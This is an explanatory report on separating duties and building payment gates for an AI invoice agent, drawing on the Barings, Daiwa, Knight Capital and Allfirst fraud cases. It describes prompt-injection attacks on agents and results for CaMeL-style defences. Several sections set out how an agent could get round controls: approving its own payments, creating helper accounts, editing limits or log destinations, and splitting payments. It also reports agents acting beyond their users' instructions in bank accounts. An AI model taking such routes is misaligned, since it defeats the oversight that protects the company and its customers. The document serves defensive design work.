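Early press reports describe a real split in Iguchi's duties in 1993. Time reported that he complained it made his losses harder to hide, and Usborne reported that he gave up trading for settlements. Helfer's later account deserves more weight. But even a real split might not have exposed him, because the bonds were already gone and he could have kept intercepting the statements. Whoever takes over a function should therefore start by checking the opening balance with an outside source. For example, a bookkeeper who takes over a company's ledger from an AI agent inherits every false entry already in it.

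In a shareholders' suit, the Osaka District Court found managers negligent for checking the bonds through the custody department instead of asking Bankers Trust, according to Yamada's summary translation in *The Daiwa Bank Case (1999)*. The court found that the branch already had rules separating the front and back offices when the illegal trades began. It could not find those rules inadequate, partly because nobody clearly understood how Iguchi had made the sales.

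The Federal Reserve's charges and the court's ruling can be reconciled, because a branch can have a rule that separates two offices and still let one person run both. The court was also right that asking Bankers Trust directly would have exposed the loss, regardless of who held which job.

Separation also depends on the parties not colluding. Daiwa's senior managers learned of the losses by late July 1995 and for almost two months directed staff to hide them from the US authorities. Helfer observed that this collusion made the fraud harder to detect.

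### Why one person held both jobs

Both offices were small, and Barings also considered the cost. When its auditors asked for an experienced person to run the Singapore back office, management replied that there was not enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager. That may have been true, but three of Leeson's four duties were signing off reconciliations or signing cheques, and someone outside the trading desk could have done those without a new full-time post.

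The High Court found in 2003 that one person often ran both the front and back offices at small brokers in Singapore, and that this increased the risk of unauthorised trading only minimally. This is the best evidence against requiring firms to separate the two jobs, but the court was deciding what an outside auditor should have suspected in 1992 and 1993, not what made the losses easy to hide. It also found that reasonable diligence by the part-time finance director would have prevented or detected the fraud. So a small firm that can't separate the jobs needs someone to closely supervise the person who does both, and Barings didn't do that either.

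Trust and success made people less inclined to ask questions. Usborne quotes a risk consultant who thought Japanese banks still relied on trusting individuals. Managers at Barings once acknowledged that Leeson's supposedly low-risk switching produced over 60% of the revenue from the group's worldwide derivatives business, but they did not ask how that was possible. Reporting lines were also unclear. Leeson nominally answered to several managers, and Clarke told MPs that nobody at Barings had accepted responsibility for his activities for the whole of 1994.

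A company that sets up an agent has much the same reasons to combine functions. One set of credentials is quicker to arrange than four, and after three months without a visible error, people are reluctant to add an approval step. The finance and IT teams may each assume that the other is watching the agent.

Outsiders missed the losses largely because they got their information from the people they were examining. Helfer explained that bank examiners rely heavily on a bank's books and on what its officials tell them, and that examinations are not designed to find fraud intended to evade them. At Barings, the auditor of the Singapore company considered its controls satisfactory. The Bank of England relied on local regulators and on management's explanations. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1995), Lord Eatwell complained that supervisors had not visited Barings in three years.

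Daiwa's examiners noticed that Iguchi held both jobs. The Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995) reports that they told the bank to separate the jobs but did not focus on what Iguchi might already have hidden by holding both. In the Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan Admits Missing Daiwa 'Clues'*, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan says his staff prepared an enforcement action in 1993, then dropped it when Daiwa promised to improve. A long compulsory absence from his desk, which US supervisors already encouraged, might have exposed Iguchi sooner.

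### Five pairs to keep apart

A designer can find the dangerous pairs of functions by tracing a transaction and identifying who else could notice a problem at each point. Before the transaction, someone can refuse the proposal, or a limit can block it. Afterwards, the record may not match the bank statement, the reported result may look implausible, or someone may ask a question. A party that carries out the transaction and also controls one of these points removes one chance of discovery.

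| Functions to separate | What went wrong in trading | The same problem in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and approve | Leeson requested margin money, and London paid without an independent check | The agent submits a payment and approves it, or has an agent that it started approve it |
| Act and log | Leeson's own back office recorded his trades; Iguchi kept the records of the bonds he sold | The agent can edit the only record of what it did |
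| Act and value | Leeson had prices changed so that switching showed a profit | The agent calculates the figure by which managers judge it |
| Act and set permissions | Iguchi ran the department that controlled access to the bonds | The agent can change its payment limit or list of approved suppliers |
| Act and answer inquiries | Leeson gave false information to auditors; Iguchi lied to examiners | The agent replies to complaints and audit questions about its own payments |

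The last pair is easy to overlook because answering questions seems like a courtesy rather than a control. In January 1995 the Singapore exchange asked Barings about a $100 million margin shortfall in account 88888. According to The Independent, the exchange's head of audit complained that Leeson's absence had left Barings unable to explain it adequately. Leeson was apparently the only person who could answer, but he should not have been the one to do it.

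Letting one party "act and log" is dangerous when that party controls the record other people use to check the act. Logging one's own actions can still be acceptable. Traders at well-run banks enter their own trades, and an agent can usefully write down what it did and why. An agent may add entries to the ledger, provided it can't change old ones and somebody else gets the bank statement directly.

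"Act" has a broad meaning here, which includes changing a supplier's bank details as well as approving a payment. If the agent may update supplier details, somebody else has to approve the update, and the record of it has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

Every pair of functions that the table separates includes either proposing or acting, but not both. Two parties are therefore enough if one proposes and acts and the other does everything else. A small company can meet the table's requirements with one agent and one bookkeeper. However, a bookkeeper who sets permissions could give themselves the power to pay. The company can prevent this by having a third party, such as the owner or an outside IT provider, set permissions.

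If a company can separate only one pair of functions at first, it should take control of permissions away from the agent, because an agent that sets its own permissions can give itself the other functions. Inquiries are a sensible next choice, since moving them may require only a new email address.

### A double payment by the invoice agent

Suppose a supplier sends a reminder about a €4,200 invoice that the company has already paid. The invoice agent makes an honest mistake, treating the reminder as a new invoice and paying the €4,200 again.

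If the agent approves its own proposals, nobody else sees the second request before the money is sent. A bookkeeper who saw it might recognise the supplier and the amount from the first.

Next, suppose the agent also controls the log. The ledger requires an invoice number for the second payment, and the reminder has only the old one. The agent makes up a number to get the entry accepted. Anyone who reads the ledger now sees two invoices and two payments, and nothing looks wrong.

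The duplicate also adds one to the weekly count, which makes the problem worse. If the agent produces that count too, managers see a slightly better week.

The company's software may have a rule that blocks a second payment of the same amount to the same supplier within 30 days. That rule would stop the duplicate, but also some legitimate payments, such as equal instalments. An agent that can change the rule therefore has an ordinary reason to relax it, and may do so long before the reminder arrives.

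Finally, an honest supplier writes to say it has received the money twice. The message goes to the invoice mailbox, which the agent reads. If the agent answers that the payments were for two separate invoices, as its ledger shows, the supplier may keep the money as credit and no one else at the company may ever find out. The company has lost track of €4,200, even though no one tried to deceive anyone.

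A workable division for a small company might look like this:

| Function | Who holds it | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The agent | Read the invoice, match it to the order and recommend payment |
| Approve | The bookkeeper | See whether the answer was yes or no |
| Act | The agent | Send payments that the bookkeeper has approved |
| Log | The bookkeeper, with statements direct from the bank | Add ledger entries, but not change or delete them |
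| Value | The bookkeeper, from the bank's records | See the weekly count |
| Set permissions | The IT provider, on the owner's written request | Ask for a change and give a reason |
| Answer inquiries | The bookkeeper, from a mailbox the agent cannot open | Draft an explanation when the bookkeeper asks for one |

Approving 50 invoices a week at two minutes each takes the bookkeeper 100 minutes. The company could save time by not requiring approval for small payments to established suppliers. It would then rely on the bank statement to find errors in those payments, so the agent's control of the ledger would matter more.

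### How an agent can regain a function

A division like this can be correct on paper and still let the agent use another party's function indirectly, by getting someone else to act for it. A consultant changed the reporting system at Leeson's request, so Leeson did not need to know how it worked, and the settlements staff altered prices for him. Gleeson and Eisenhammer report that he also gave staff standing instructions to shred one copy of the papers for account 88888 and bring him the other.

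**Shared credentials.** An agent may log in to the accounting system as the finance manager because that was the quickest way to set it up. Its approvals then appear under the manager's name, so a reviewer reading the log will conclude that a person approved the payment. If the approval system sends "click here to approve" messages to an inbox the agent reads, the agent can approve its own payments without knowing anyone's password. An inbox that receives password resets or one-time codes creates the same risk. Each party needs its own credentials, and all of these messages should go where the agent cannot open them.

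**Write access to configuration.** The payment limit, the list of approved suppliers and the address the log is sent to are all settings, often stored in ordinary files. An agent that can write to the folder containing those files can change the settings, even if it has no permission to change them in the accounting software. A change to the log's destination deserves particular attention because it resembles what Leeson did with the London reports. The account still recorded his trades, but the people who needed to see it no longer could.

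**Authority to create accounts or other agents.** If the software requires two different users for each payment, an agent that can create users can create a second one and use it to approve the payment. An agent that can start other agents can tell one of them to review its work. The software records two names even though one party controls both. A company should therefore treat any account or agent that the invoice agent creates or instructs as the invoice agent itself, and bar them all from the same functions.

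An agent can also influence a decision through the data that the other party sees, even when it has none of these routes.

To find indirect routes, a reviewer can take one function at a time and follow the chain that Saltzer and Schroeder described until no new names appear. Suppose only the IT provider may change the payment limit. The limit is in a file that an automatic update program can write to. That program's password is in a shared store, which the invoice agent can read because it keeps the bank password there. So the agent can use the program's password to set its own limit. Moving that password to a store the agent can't read closes the route.

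### Static and dynamic separation

A company can enforce a division of functions in two ways. Under static separation, a party that holds one function may never hold the other. Under dynamic separation, a party may hold both but may not use both on the same transaction.

Suppose two clerks, Anna and Ben, can each enter payments and approve them. Static separation would have Anna only enter payments and Ben only approve them, so payments would stop whenever Ben was ill. Dynamic separation would let either of them do either job, as long as nobody approved a payment they had entered. With a third clerk, this rule would let the office keep making payments when any one of them was away.

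Dynamic separation requires more of the software, which must record who did what on each transaction and have a rule for what counts as one transaction. The second requirement is harder to meet. If Anna changes a supplier's bank details on Monday and approves a payment to that supplier on Tuesday, the software may treat these as unrelated transactions and allow both, even though she has chosen where the money goes and approved sending it. The company can fix this by having the software treat a change of bank details as part of every payment that relies on it.

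Account 88888 shows the problem on a larger scale. A dynamic rule could have stopped Leeson from settling his own trades. But the month-end entries that brought the account to zero did not belong to any one trade, so the rule would have had nothing to compare them with. A static rule barring traders from making or ordering entries in the books would have covered them.

The Osaka court's standard for Daiwa mostly addressed which positions a person holds at a given time. The court said directors should keep one person from holding both positions at once and, where they could not, take measures to counteract the risk.

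For an agent, static separation is the better default for all five pairs. Dynamic separation requires telling the parties apart, which is easy with Anna and Ben but harder with agents. A company may run ten copies of the invoice agent under ten names, and a rule that stops copy 3 from approving its own payments will let copy 4 approve them, even though copy 4 may misread the same reminder in the same way. A static rule that no copy may approve a payment can be enforced without knowing which copy did what.

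Dynamic separation is still useful for the people around the agent. In the small company above, the owner could approve payments while the bookkeeper is on holiday. The software should then stop the owner from approving an invoice for something the owner ordered.

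## Giving execution and limits to a separate system

A payment limit protects a company only if it takes effect before the money leaves and the agent cannot change it. Securities regulators wrote both conditions into their rules as computers took over placing orders.

### Checking orders before they reach the market

Some US brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's own identification, so a customer's mistaken order can reach the exchange as the broker's. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires the broker to check both these orders and its own before they go out. The checks must stop orders that would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must also restrict its trading systems to people and accounts it has approved.

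The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires the broker to keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* explains that a broker may assign specific regulatory checks to a client only if the client is also a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. A broker may also use another firm's software if the broker keeps exclusive control and investigates the product instead of relying on the seller's assurances.

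Brokers have broken this part of the rule without meaning to. FINRA oversees US brokers, and its *Market Access Rule* describes firms that didn't understand how their vendors' controls worked and firms that let a trading venue set their financial limits on its own. A company that buys an agent with a built-in spending limit should find out who can change that limit.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), better known as RTS 6, requires automatic limits on the price, value and size of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Several of its other requirements would suit an agent that makes payments:

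- Every order counts towards the limits as soon as the firm sends it.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system switches off until a designated person turns it back on.
- Staff may override a limit only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management has to verify the override, and a designated person has to authorise it.
- A firm that gives clients access to a market applies its own limits to their orders, whatever checks the clients have, and only that firm may change those limits.

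RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, says a single decision should be enough to do this. But a kill function can't reverse trades that have already gone through, so a firm whose orders execute within seconds depends mainly on the automatic limits.

### Knight Capital's missing gate

In about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital built up positions that cost it more than $460 million. Nobody was trying to deceive anyone. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a faulty software update. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

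Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and no second person reviewed the work. When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders carrying that flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. Without one, the router kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. It made about 4 million trades, or roughly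 19,000 for each customer order.

Knight had several checks on orders before they reached the router, but no adequate check between the router and the market. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. A gate that blocked any shares beyond what the customer had ordered would have stopped the problem almost at once.

Knight also had no program to stop new orders when the account holding the unwanted trades exceeded its $2 million limit. This account was for positions that Knight couldn't match to an order, and it resembled the error account in which Leeson hid his trades. Knight ended up with $6.65 billion of positions, over 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

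Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Rule 15c3-5 had applied to Knight since July 2011, and Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it. In its review, the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

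A gate therefore belongs after the last component that can create or change an action. Suppose a company checks the invoice agent's decisions and then passes them to a script that sends the bank transfers. If the script resends a transfer whenever the bank is slow to respond, it could pay one approved invoice several times. A gate between the script and the bank could catch the repeated payments, which the earlier check would miss.

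### Planning before reading

The text an AI agent reads can change what it tries to do, a weakness Knight's router did not have. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent will process. For example, an attacker might add a line in white type to an invoice, instructing the agent to send the money to a different account.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six designs that limit the damage. They are based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design gives up some flexibility.

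In the plan-then-execute pattern, an agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data. For example, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. Instructions planted in a calendar entry cannot add a third action or change the address, but they can change what the email says.

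| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make that document's answer wrong |
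| Dual LLM | One model plans and can use tools; another reads outside text and cannot | Change a value that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Change a value that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first action, but not the reply |

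The paper illustrates map-reduce with an agent that finds the month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to count it as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same by sending an actual invoice.

### How CaMeL handles a payment

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute designs with checks on each action. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts in detail. If the invoice agent used it, a payment might go like this:

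1. The bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the invoice that arrived this morning. A "privileged" model, which is the planner, writes a short program for the task in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the invoice.
2. The program calls a "quarantined" model, which reads the invoice and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. This model has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything calculated from those values inherits the tags.
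4. Before the interpreter makes the payment, it runs a policy. This is a small function that examines the requested action, its details and their tags, then allows or denies it.

The planted line can't add a payment, because the model that reads it can't make payments and the model that plans never reads it. But the line could cause the quarantined model to return the wrong account number. The tag would show that the number came from the invoice, so the interpreter and the policy, which together act as the gate, would deny the payment if the policy accepts only account numbers from the company's supplier file.

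### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents everyday tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging software, and plants malicious instructions in the data. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with the policy checks off and on. They repeated each task three times and tried nine attacks on it. The table leaves out the attacked runs that did not finish.

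| CaMeL's policy checks | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

In all four rows, the planner is kept away from outside text, so the rows show what the policy checks add to that separation. The separation itself blocks many attacks, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a sensible plan for the task.

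The separation failed in two of those easier cases, when the checks were off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could carry out any action named in the file, so the attacker could again control the agent's tools through its text.

With the checks on, CaMeL resisted every attack but completed only 37.5% of the tasks. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are over 20 percentage points, but Nikolaou and colleagues got the same result using a different model and no attacks. In their test, CaMeL completed 6 of the same 16 banking tasks, and 49 of 97 tasks across all four kinds of software. Both groups used models that are no longer the strongest available. Better planners should fail less often, but they won't help where the policy forbids the only way to do the task.

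Several of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which is also most of an invoice agent's job. A strict policy blocks these tasks because the details come from an untrusted source.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, RANDORI, gets around the problem with "endorsement". The planner may declare in its program that it will accept a particular piece of outside data, but it must do so before the data is read. RANDORI completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and resisted 1,294 of 1,296 attacks across three models. Without endorsement, it blocked every attack but completed fewer tasks.

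Both successful attacks came from the same combination, in which the user told the agent to pay whatever a file requested and the attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. This attack worked in two of three runs with GPT-5.2 and in none of the six runs with the other two models. An invoice agent faces the same attack whenever someone sends it a forged invoice, so RANDORI's overall success rate of 99.8% is a poor guide to how safely such a design would pay invoices.

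### CaMeL's successors

Three projects in 2026 extended CaMeL to situations that the original handles badly. CaMeL checks each action when the program reaches it, so it can't easily express a rule about a whole sequence of actions. One of the projects, CaMeLoT, checks the planner's entire program before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. A company could use this to require that someone confirm a supplier's new bank details before the agent pays into that account. If CaMeLoT finds a violation, it sends the planner a description of the problem and requests a better plan.

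Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT on seven unsafe plans for a computer security desk. It caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This gap was expected because they chose rules that CaMeL cannot express. In a more realistic trial, a user said there was no time for approval and told the agent to skip it. The planner left out the approval step, and CaMeLoT rejected the plan. CaMeLoT cannot check facts that emerge only while a program runs, such as who has access to a shared file, so it works alongside CaMeL's checks.

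*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) deals with agents that pass work to one another. If each agent has its own copy of CaMeL, text from an invoice can leave the first agent as data and reach the second as part of its instructions. The proposed interpreter keeps untrusted data out of the second agent's instructions and preserves the tags on values passed between agents. The evaluation used a trivial policy, so it tested the separation but not the rules a company would want for payments.

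Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to control. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes branch steering, an attack in which someone who can alter the page sends the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. If a plan includes "if the page shows an overdue notice, pay now", the attacker can display the notice to trigger the payment. Writing a policy is also difficult, because the only action the gate can check may be a click, which could open a menu or send €48,000.

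### What a gate lets through

CaMeL and CaMeLoT treat the user's request as trusted and are designed for threats that come from outside data. They protect well against planted instructions but much less against a planner that is mistaken or misbehaving. If the planner wrongly decides to pay an approved supplier €4,200, every detail of the payment may come from a trusted source and satisfy the policy.

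Endorsement weakens the protection further. Garby and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that a plan without endorsements cannot get round the policy, even if an attacker controls the planner, provided that the developers label the data correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. But their system does not limit what an over-permissive planner can endorse. They suggest that the surrounding software could restrict endorsements. For the invoice agent, the company might let the planner endorse an amount on an invoice but never an account number.

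The planner must not be able to edit the policy functions, the payment limit or the supplier list, because a planner that can edit the gate can act without an endorsement. People can also disable a gate by accident, as Knight did when it moved the counter. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to record when someone changes trading software, what they changed, who made the change and who approved it.

The gate also has to check the action without relying on the planner's description of it. If refunds are exempt from the amount limit and the planner decides which payments to label as refunds, a mislabelled payment of any size would go through. A gate can avoid this by reading the amount and account number from the transfer it is about to send, and by looking up independently whether the supplier is owed a refund. The gate should then send exactly the transfer it checked, because a planner that sends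 the transfer itself could change the details after getting permission.

Even well-designed software can have gaps in what it tracks, and Garby and colleagues found one in CaMeL. CaMeL marks a value as secret when a program changes it because of a secret, but not when a program leaves it unchanged for the same reason. An attacker could have the agent email an unchanged value without triggering the policy, and learn from it that a customer's balance was above some figure.

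### One payment through a gate

Suppose the company puts a gate between the invoice agent and the bank. The gate allows up to €10,000 per payment and €60,000 per day, and pays only into accounts on a list of approved suppliers. The agent can't change the limits or the list, and the bank accepts transfers only from the gate.

The agent has already made eight payments of €4,200 today, for a total of €33,600. It now asks to pay another €4,200. The gate compares the amount with the limit, looks up the account number in its own list, and adds the amount to the day's total. All three checks pass, so it sends the money. The rest of the day does not go as smoothly:

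| Request | Amount limit | Supplier list | Daily total if paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4,200 to an approved supplier | Pass | Pass | €37,800 | Paid |
| €4,200 to an account number from a forged invoice | Pass | Fail | €42,000 | Refused |
| €48,000 for equipment | Fail | Pass | €85,800 | Refused |
| €9,600, part 1 of 5 | Pass | Pass | €47,400 | Paid |
| €9,600, part 2 of 5 | Pass | Pass | €57,000 | Paid |
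| €9,600, part 3 of 5 | Pass | Pass | €66,600 | Refused |

The €48,000 invoice exceeds both the per-payment limit and the daily limit, so the agent splits it into five payments that are each within the per-payment limit. The agent may not be trying to deceive anyone, since its job is to clear invoices and some suppliers accept instalments. The daily limit blocks the third payment, but only after the first two have sent €19,200.

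A lower daily total would stop the splitting sooner but would also block ordinary payments on busy days. A separate limit of €10,000 a day for each supplier would be better, since it would refuse the second part. The company also has to prevent the agent from sending the remaining €28,800 the next morning, when the total resets to zero. It could adapt the automatic switch-off from RTS 6 by having the gate suspend payments to a supplier after any refusal until the bookkeeper has reviewed the refusal.

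The gate must add each payment to the day's total when it sends the payment, without waiting for the bank statement. Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders. The gate must also handle requests one at a time. If ten copies of the agent each requested €9,600 when the total was €37,800, and the gate checked all ten requests before updating the total, it would approve every one and the company would pay out €133,800 that day.

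A limit on total daily payments also caps the company's losses. The earlier estimate that about €42,000 could go missing between daily checks assumed that the agent kept to its usual ten payments. With this gate, at most €60,000 could go missing in a day, however the agent behaves, as long as it has no other way to pay.

The three checks would not catch the duplicate payment of €4,200 that the agent made after misreading a reminder, because the amount is small and the supplier is on the list. The comparison that Knight lacked would help. The gate could keep its own copy of the company's purchase orders and deduct each payment from the amount still due on the order. The second €4,200 would then exceed the amount left, whatever invoice number the agent had made up.

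### Who should hold the gate

Three parties could plausibly control the gate: the team that operates the agent, a separate team in the same company, or an outside institution such as the bank.

| Holder | What it can compare with the payment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's operator | Invoices, orders and the agent's plan | It wants the agent to finish its work, and may run the gate on the same systems |
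| Separate team | Orders and its own supplier list | It needs time and current information, and managers can overrule it |
| Bank | Account number, amount and running total | It cannot tell whether the company owes the money |

The operator understands the agent best and can adjust the gate fastest, but that speed is also a risk. When a limit blocks a legitimate payment on a Friday afternoon, the easiest solution is to raise the limit, and nobody may remember to lower it on Monday. FINRA expects brokers to document the reason for any change to a limit and to make sure temporary changes revert. An operator that controls its own gate should at least have software that reverses temporary changes automatically.

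A separate team is a better choice to control execution and limits if it is independent in practice. Under RTS 6, the people who monitor trading algorithms may be employees or outsiders, but they must not be "hierarchically dependent on the trader" and must be able to challenge the trader. A finance team that reports to the manager whose budget depends on the agent would fail this test. The separate team should also be able to stop all the agent's payments with one decision, and the company should say in advance when to use that power. Knight's staff had to work out when to stop trading while they were losing about $10 million a minute.

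Of the parties that could hold the limits, the bank will be the hardest for the agent and its operator to influence. Its position is much like that of a broker, which applies its own limits to a customer's orders under Rule 15c3-5.

Large US banks have recently started to use this position. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2026 that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). Four of the biggest banks now turn away agents that use a customer's login, according to *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026). Outside agents may see account information but cannot move money on their own. In November JPMorgan also began to block purchases by agents using card details that customers had given them (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit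 Cards*, 2026).

The banks were responding partly to what they had already seen. 김 (2026) reports in *AI가 고객 계좌에 멋대로 접속⋯美은행 '비상'*, a Korean article based on Axios's reporting, that banks had found agents working in customers' accounts and that some agents appeared to have tried to act independently of their users' instructions.

A complete ban is a crude way to limit an AI agent, and some institutions allow more. The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to analyse their investments and place trades. Hong reports that customers have to approve each trade and that the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

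A bank can apply special limits to an agent only if it can tell the agent apart from the customer, and an agent that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer. Meta, whose Muse agent can connect to bank accounts, is working with the software company Sierra on a standard called Poppy. The standard would let a personal agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission.

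The small company in the example can have both its bank and its bookkeeper control the agent's payments. The owner sets a daily limit and a list of approved accounts with the bank, using a login the agent has never had. The bookkeeper controls a second gate that compares payments with purchase orders, which the bank cannot do. If the agent gets around the bookkeeper's gate, it still cannot exceed the daily limit or pay into an account the owner has not approved.

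## Confirming actions and data with an independent source

A gate that the agent cannot edit can still approve a bad payment if it compares the payment with false data. Checks made after a payment have the same weakness. Allfirst, a bank in Baltimore, had separate people to confirm its trades, value them and measure their risk, but for years those people relied on information from the trader they were checking.

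### Three offices under one treasurer

Allfirst, a bank owned by Allied Irish Banks (AIB) of Dublin, hired John Rusnak in July 1993 to trade currencies with the bank's own money. He had lost $691.2 million by the time Allfirst caught him in February 2002. The main account is Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002), better known as the Ludwig report. The investigators called their findings preliminary because they had only 30 days and Rusnak refused to speak to them.

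On paper, Allfirst divided the work properly among a front, a middle and a back office. Each had its own head, but all three heads reported to the treasurer, David Cronin, who was responsible for both trading profits and trading controls. The middle and back offices had once reported to Bob Ray, the head of the front office. Allfirst changed this after a supervisor recommended it, but Cronin too often deferred to Ray when the offices disagreed.

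Rusnak claimed to profit from small price differences between currency options and other currency contracts, but much of his trading was a simple bet that the yen would rise. The yen fell, and around 1997 he began to hide his losses with fictitious trades.

### A pair of options that moved no money

A bank can often spot a fictitious trade because no money moves on the due date. Rusnak got around this by entering false options in pairs.

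A put option gives its buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price, and the buyer pays a premium for this right. If the fixed price is far above the market price, the option is "deep in the money" and already valuable, so the premium is large.

Suppose Rusnak has a real loss of $10 million to hide. He enters two false trades with a bank in Tokyo. In one, Allfirst sells the bank a deep-in-the-money put on the yen for $10 million, and the option expires the same day. In the other, Allfirst buys a put with the same strike price, also for $10 million, but this one expires in a month.

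| | Option sold | Option bought | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10 million in | $10 million out | No payment |
| Books when he enters the pair | $10 million debt | $10 million asset | Zero |
| Books the next morning | Nothing, because it has expired | $10 million asset | $10 million asset |

The false asset cancels the real loss, so the desk appears to have broken even. When the second option expires, Rusnak replaces it with a new pair.

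The trades made no sense, because options with different expiry dates should have different premiums. The Tokyo bank would also have had to pay $10 million for an option and let it lapse the same day, even though exercising it would have recovered about $10 million. Nobody at Allfirst noticed, because no report listed the one-day options as they expired and the software did not alert anyone when a valuable option went unused.

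The equal premiums also kept the cash reconciliation from exposing the pair, because the back office expected no payment and none came. Asking the Tokyo bank whether it had made the trades was the only routine check that could still expose them.

### Why the back office stopped asking

Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade. Rusnak at first forged confirmations from brokers, but he mostly stopped in September 1998, apparently because he had persuaded a back-office employee that his pairs of trades did not need confirming, arguing that no cash changed hands. The exception may have suited the employee, who would otherwise have had to call Tokyo or Singapore in the middle of the night. Rusnak also bullied back-office staff. The employee later said that senior colleagues had approved the exception at a meeting in early 2000, but the investigators could not corroborate this, and the practice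 had begun well before then.

Contrary to Rusnak's argument, confirming a trade matters more when it involves no net payment, because the bank won't have a missing payment to show that the trade is false. The investigators recommended documented confirmations "even if there is no cash movement".

The exception lasted until December 2001, when a supervisor saw two tickets without confirmations on the employee's desk. The supervisor said that every trade had to be confirmed, and that options with different expiry dates did not offset each other anyway. The employee did not confirm the two trades. On 30 January 2002 the supervisor found two more unconfirmed tickets, had the employee go through the files, and learned of 12 unconfirmed trades. The employee called the supposed counterparties that night. They either had no record of the options or did not trade such options.

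Two days later Rusnak left 12 written confirmations on the employee's desk. He had made them on his own computer, where he kept them in a file called "fake docs". The back office thought they looked forged and insisted on confirming by telephone. On Monday, 4 February, Rusnak did not come to work.

### Debts that were missing from the books

Confirming the trades in a bank's books exposes fictitious ones, but it doesn't reveal debts missing from the books. Such debts accounted for more than half of Allfirst's loss.

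In 2001 Rusnak sold five genuine deep-in-the-money options to buyers including Citibank and Bank of America, for a total of about $300 million. Each option lasted a year, so the premiums were in effect loans that Allfirst would have to repay. He then entered false trades that made it look as if Allfirst had bought the options back, which removed the debts from its books. When AIB and Allfirst worked out the total loss, they found $291.6 million of false assets and $397.3 million of unrecorded debts. The rest was $2.3 million of ordinary trading losses from 2002.

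The back office could have caught each false repurchase by confirming it on the day. After that, someone checking Allfirst's list of open trades would have found nothing to question, and would have had to ask Citibank for its list of everything open between the two banks. The investigators therefore recommended that AIB confirm all open transactions with every counterparty once a year, on the same date.

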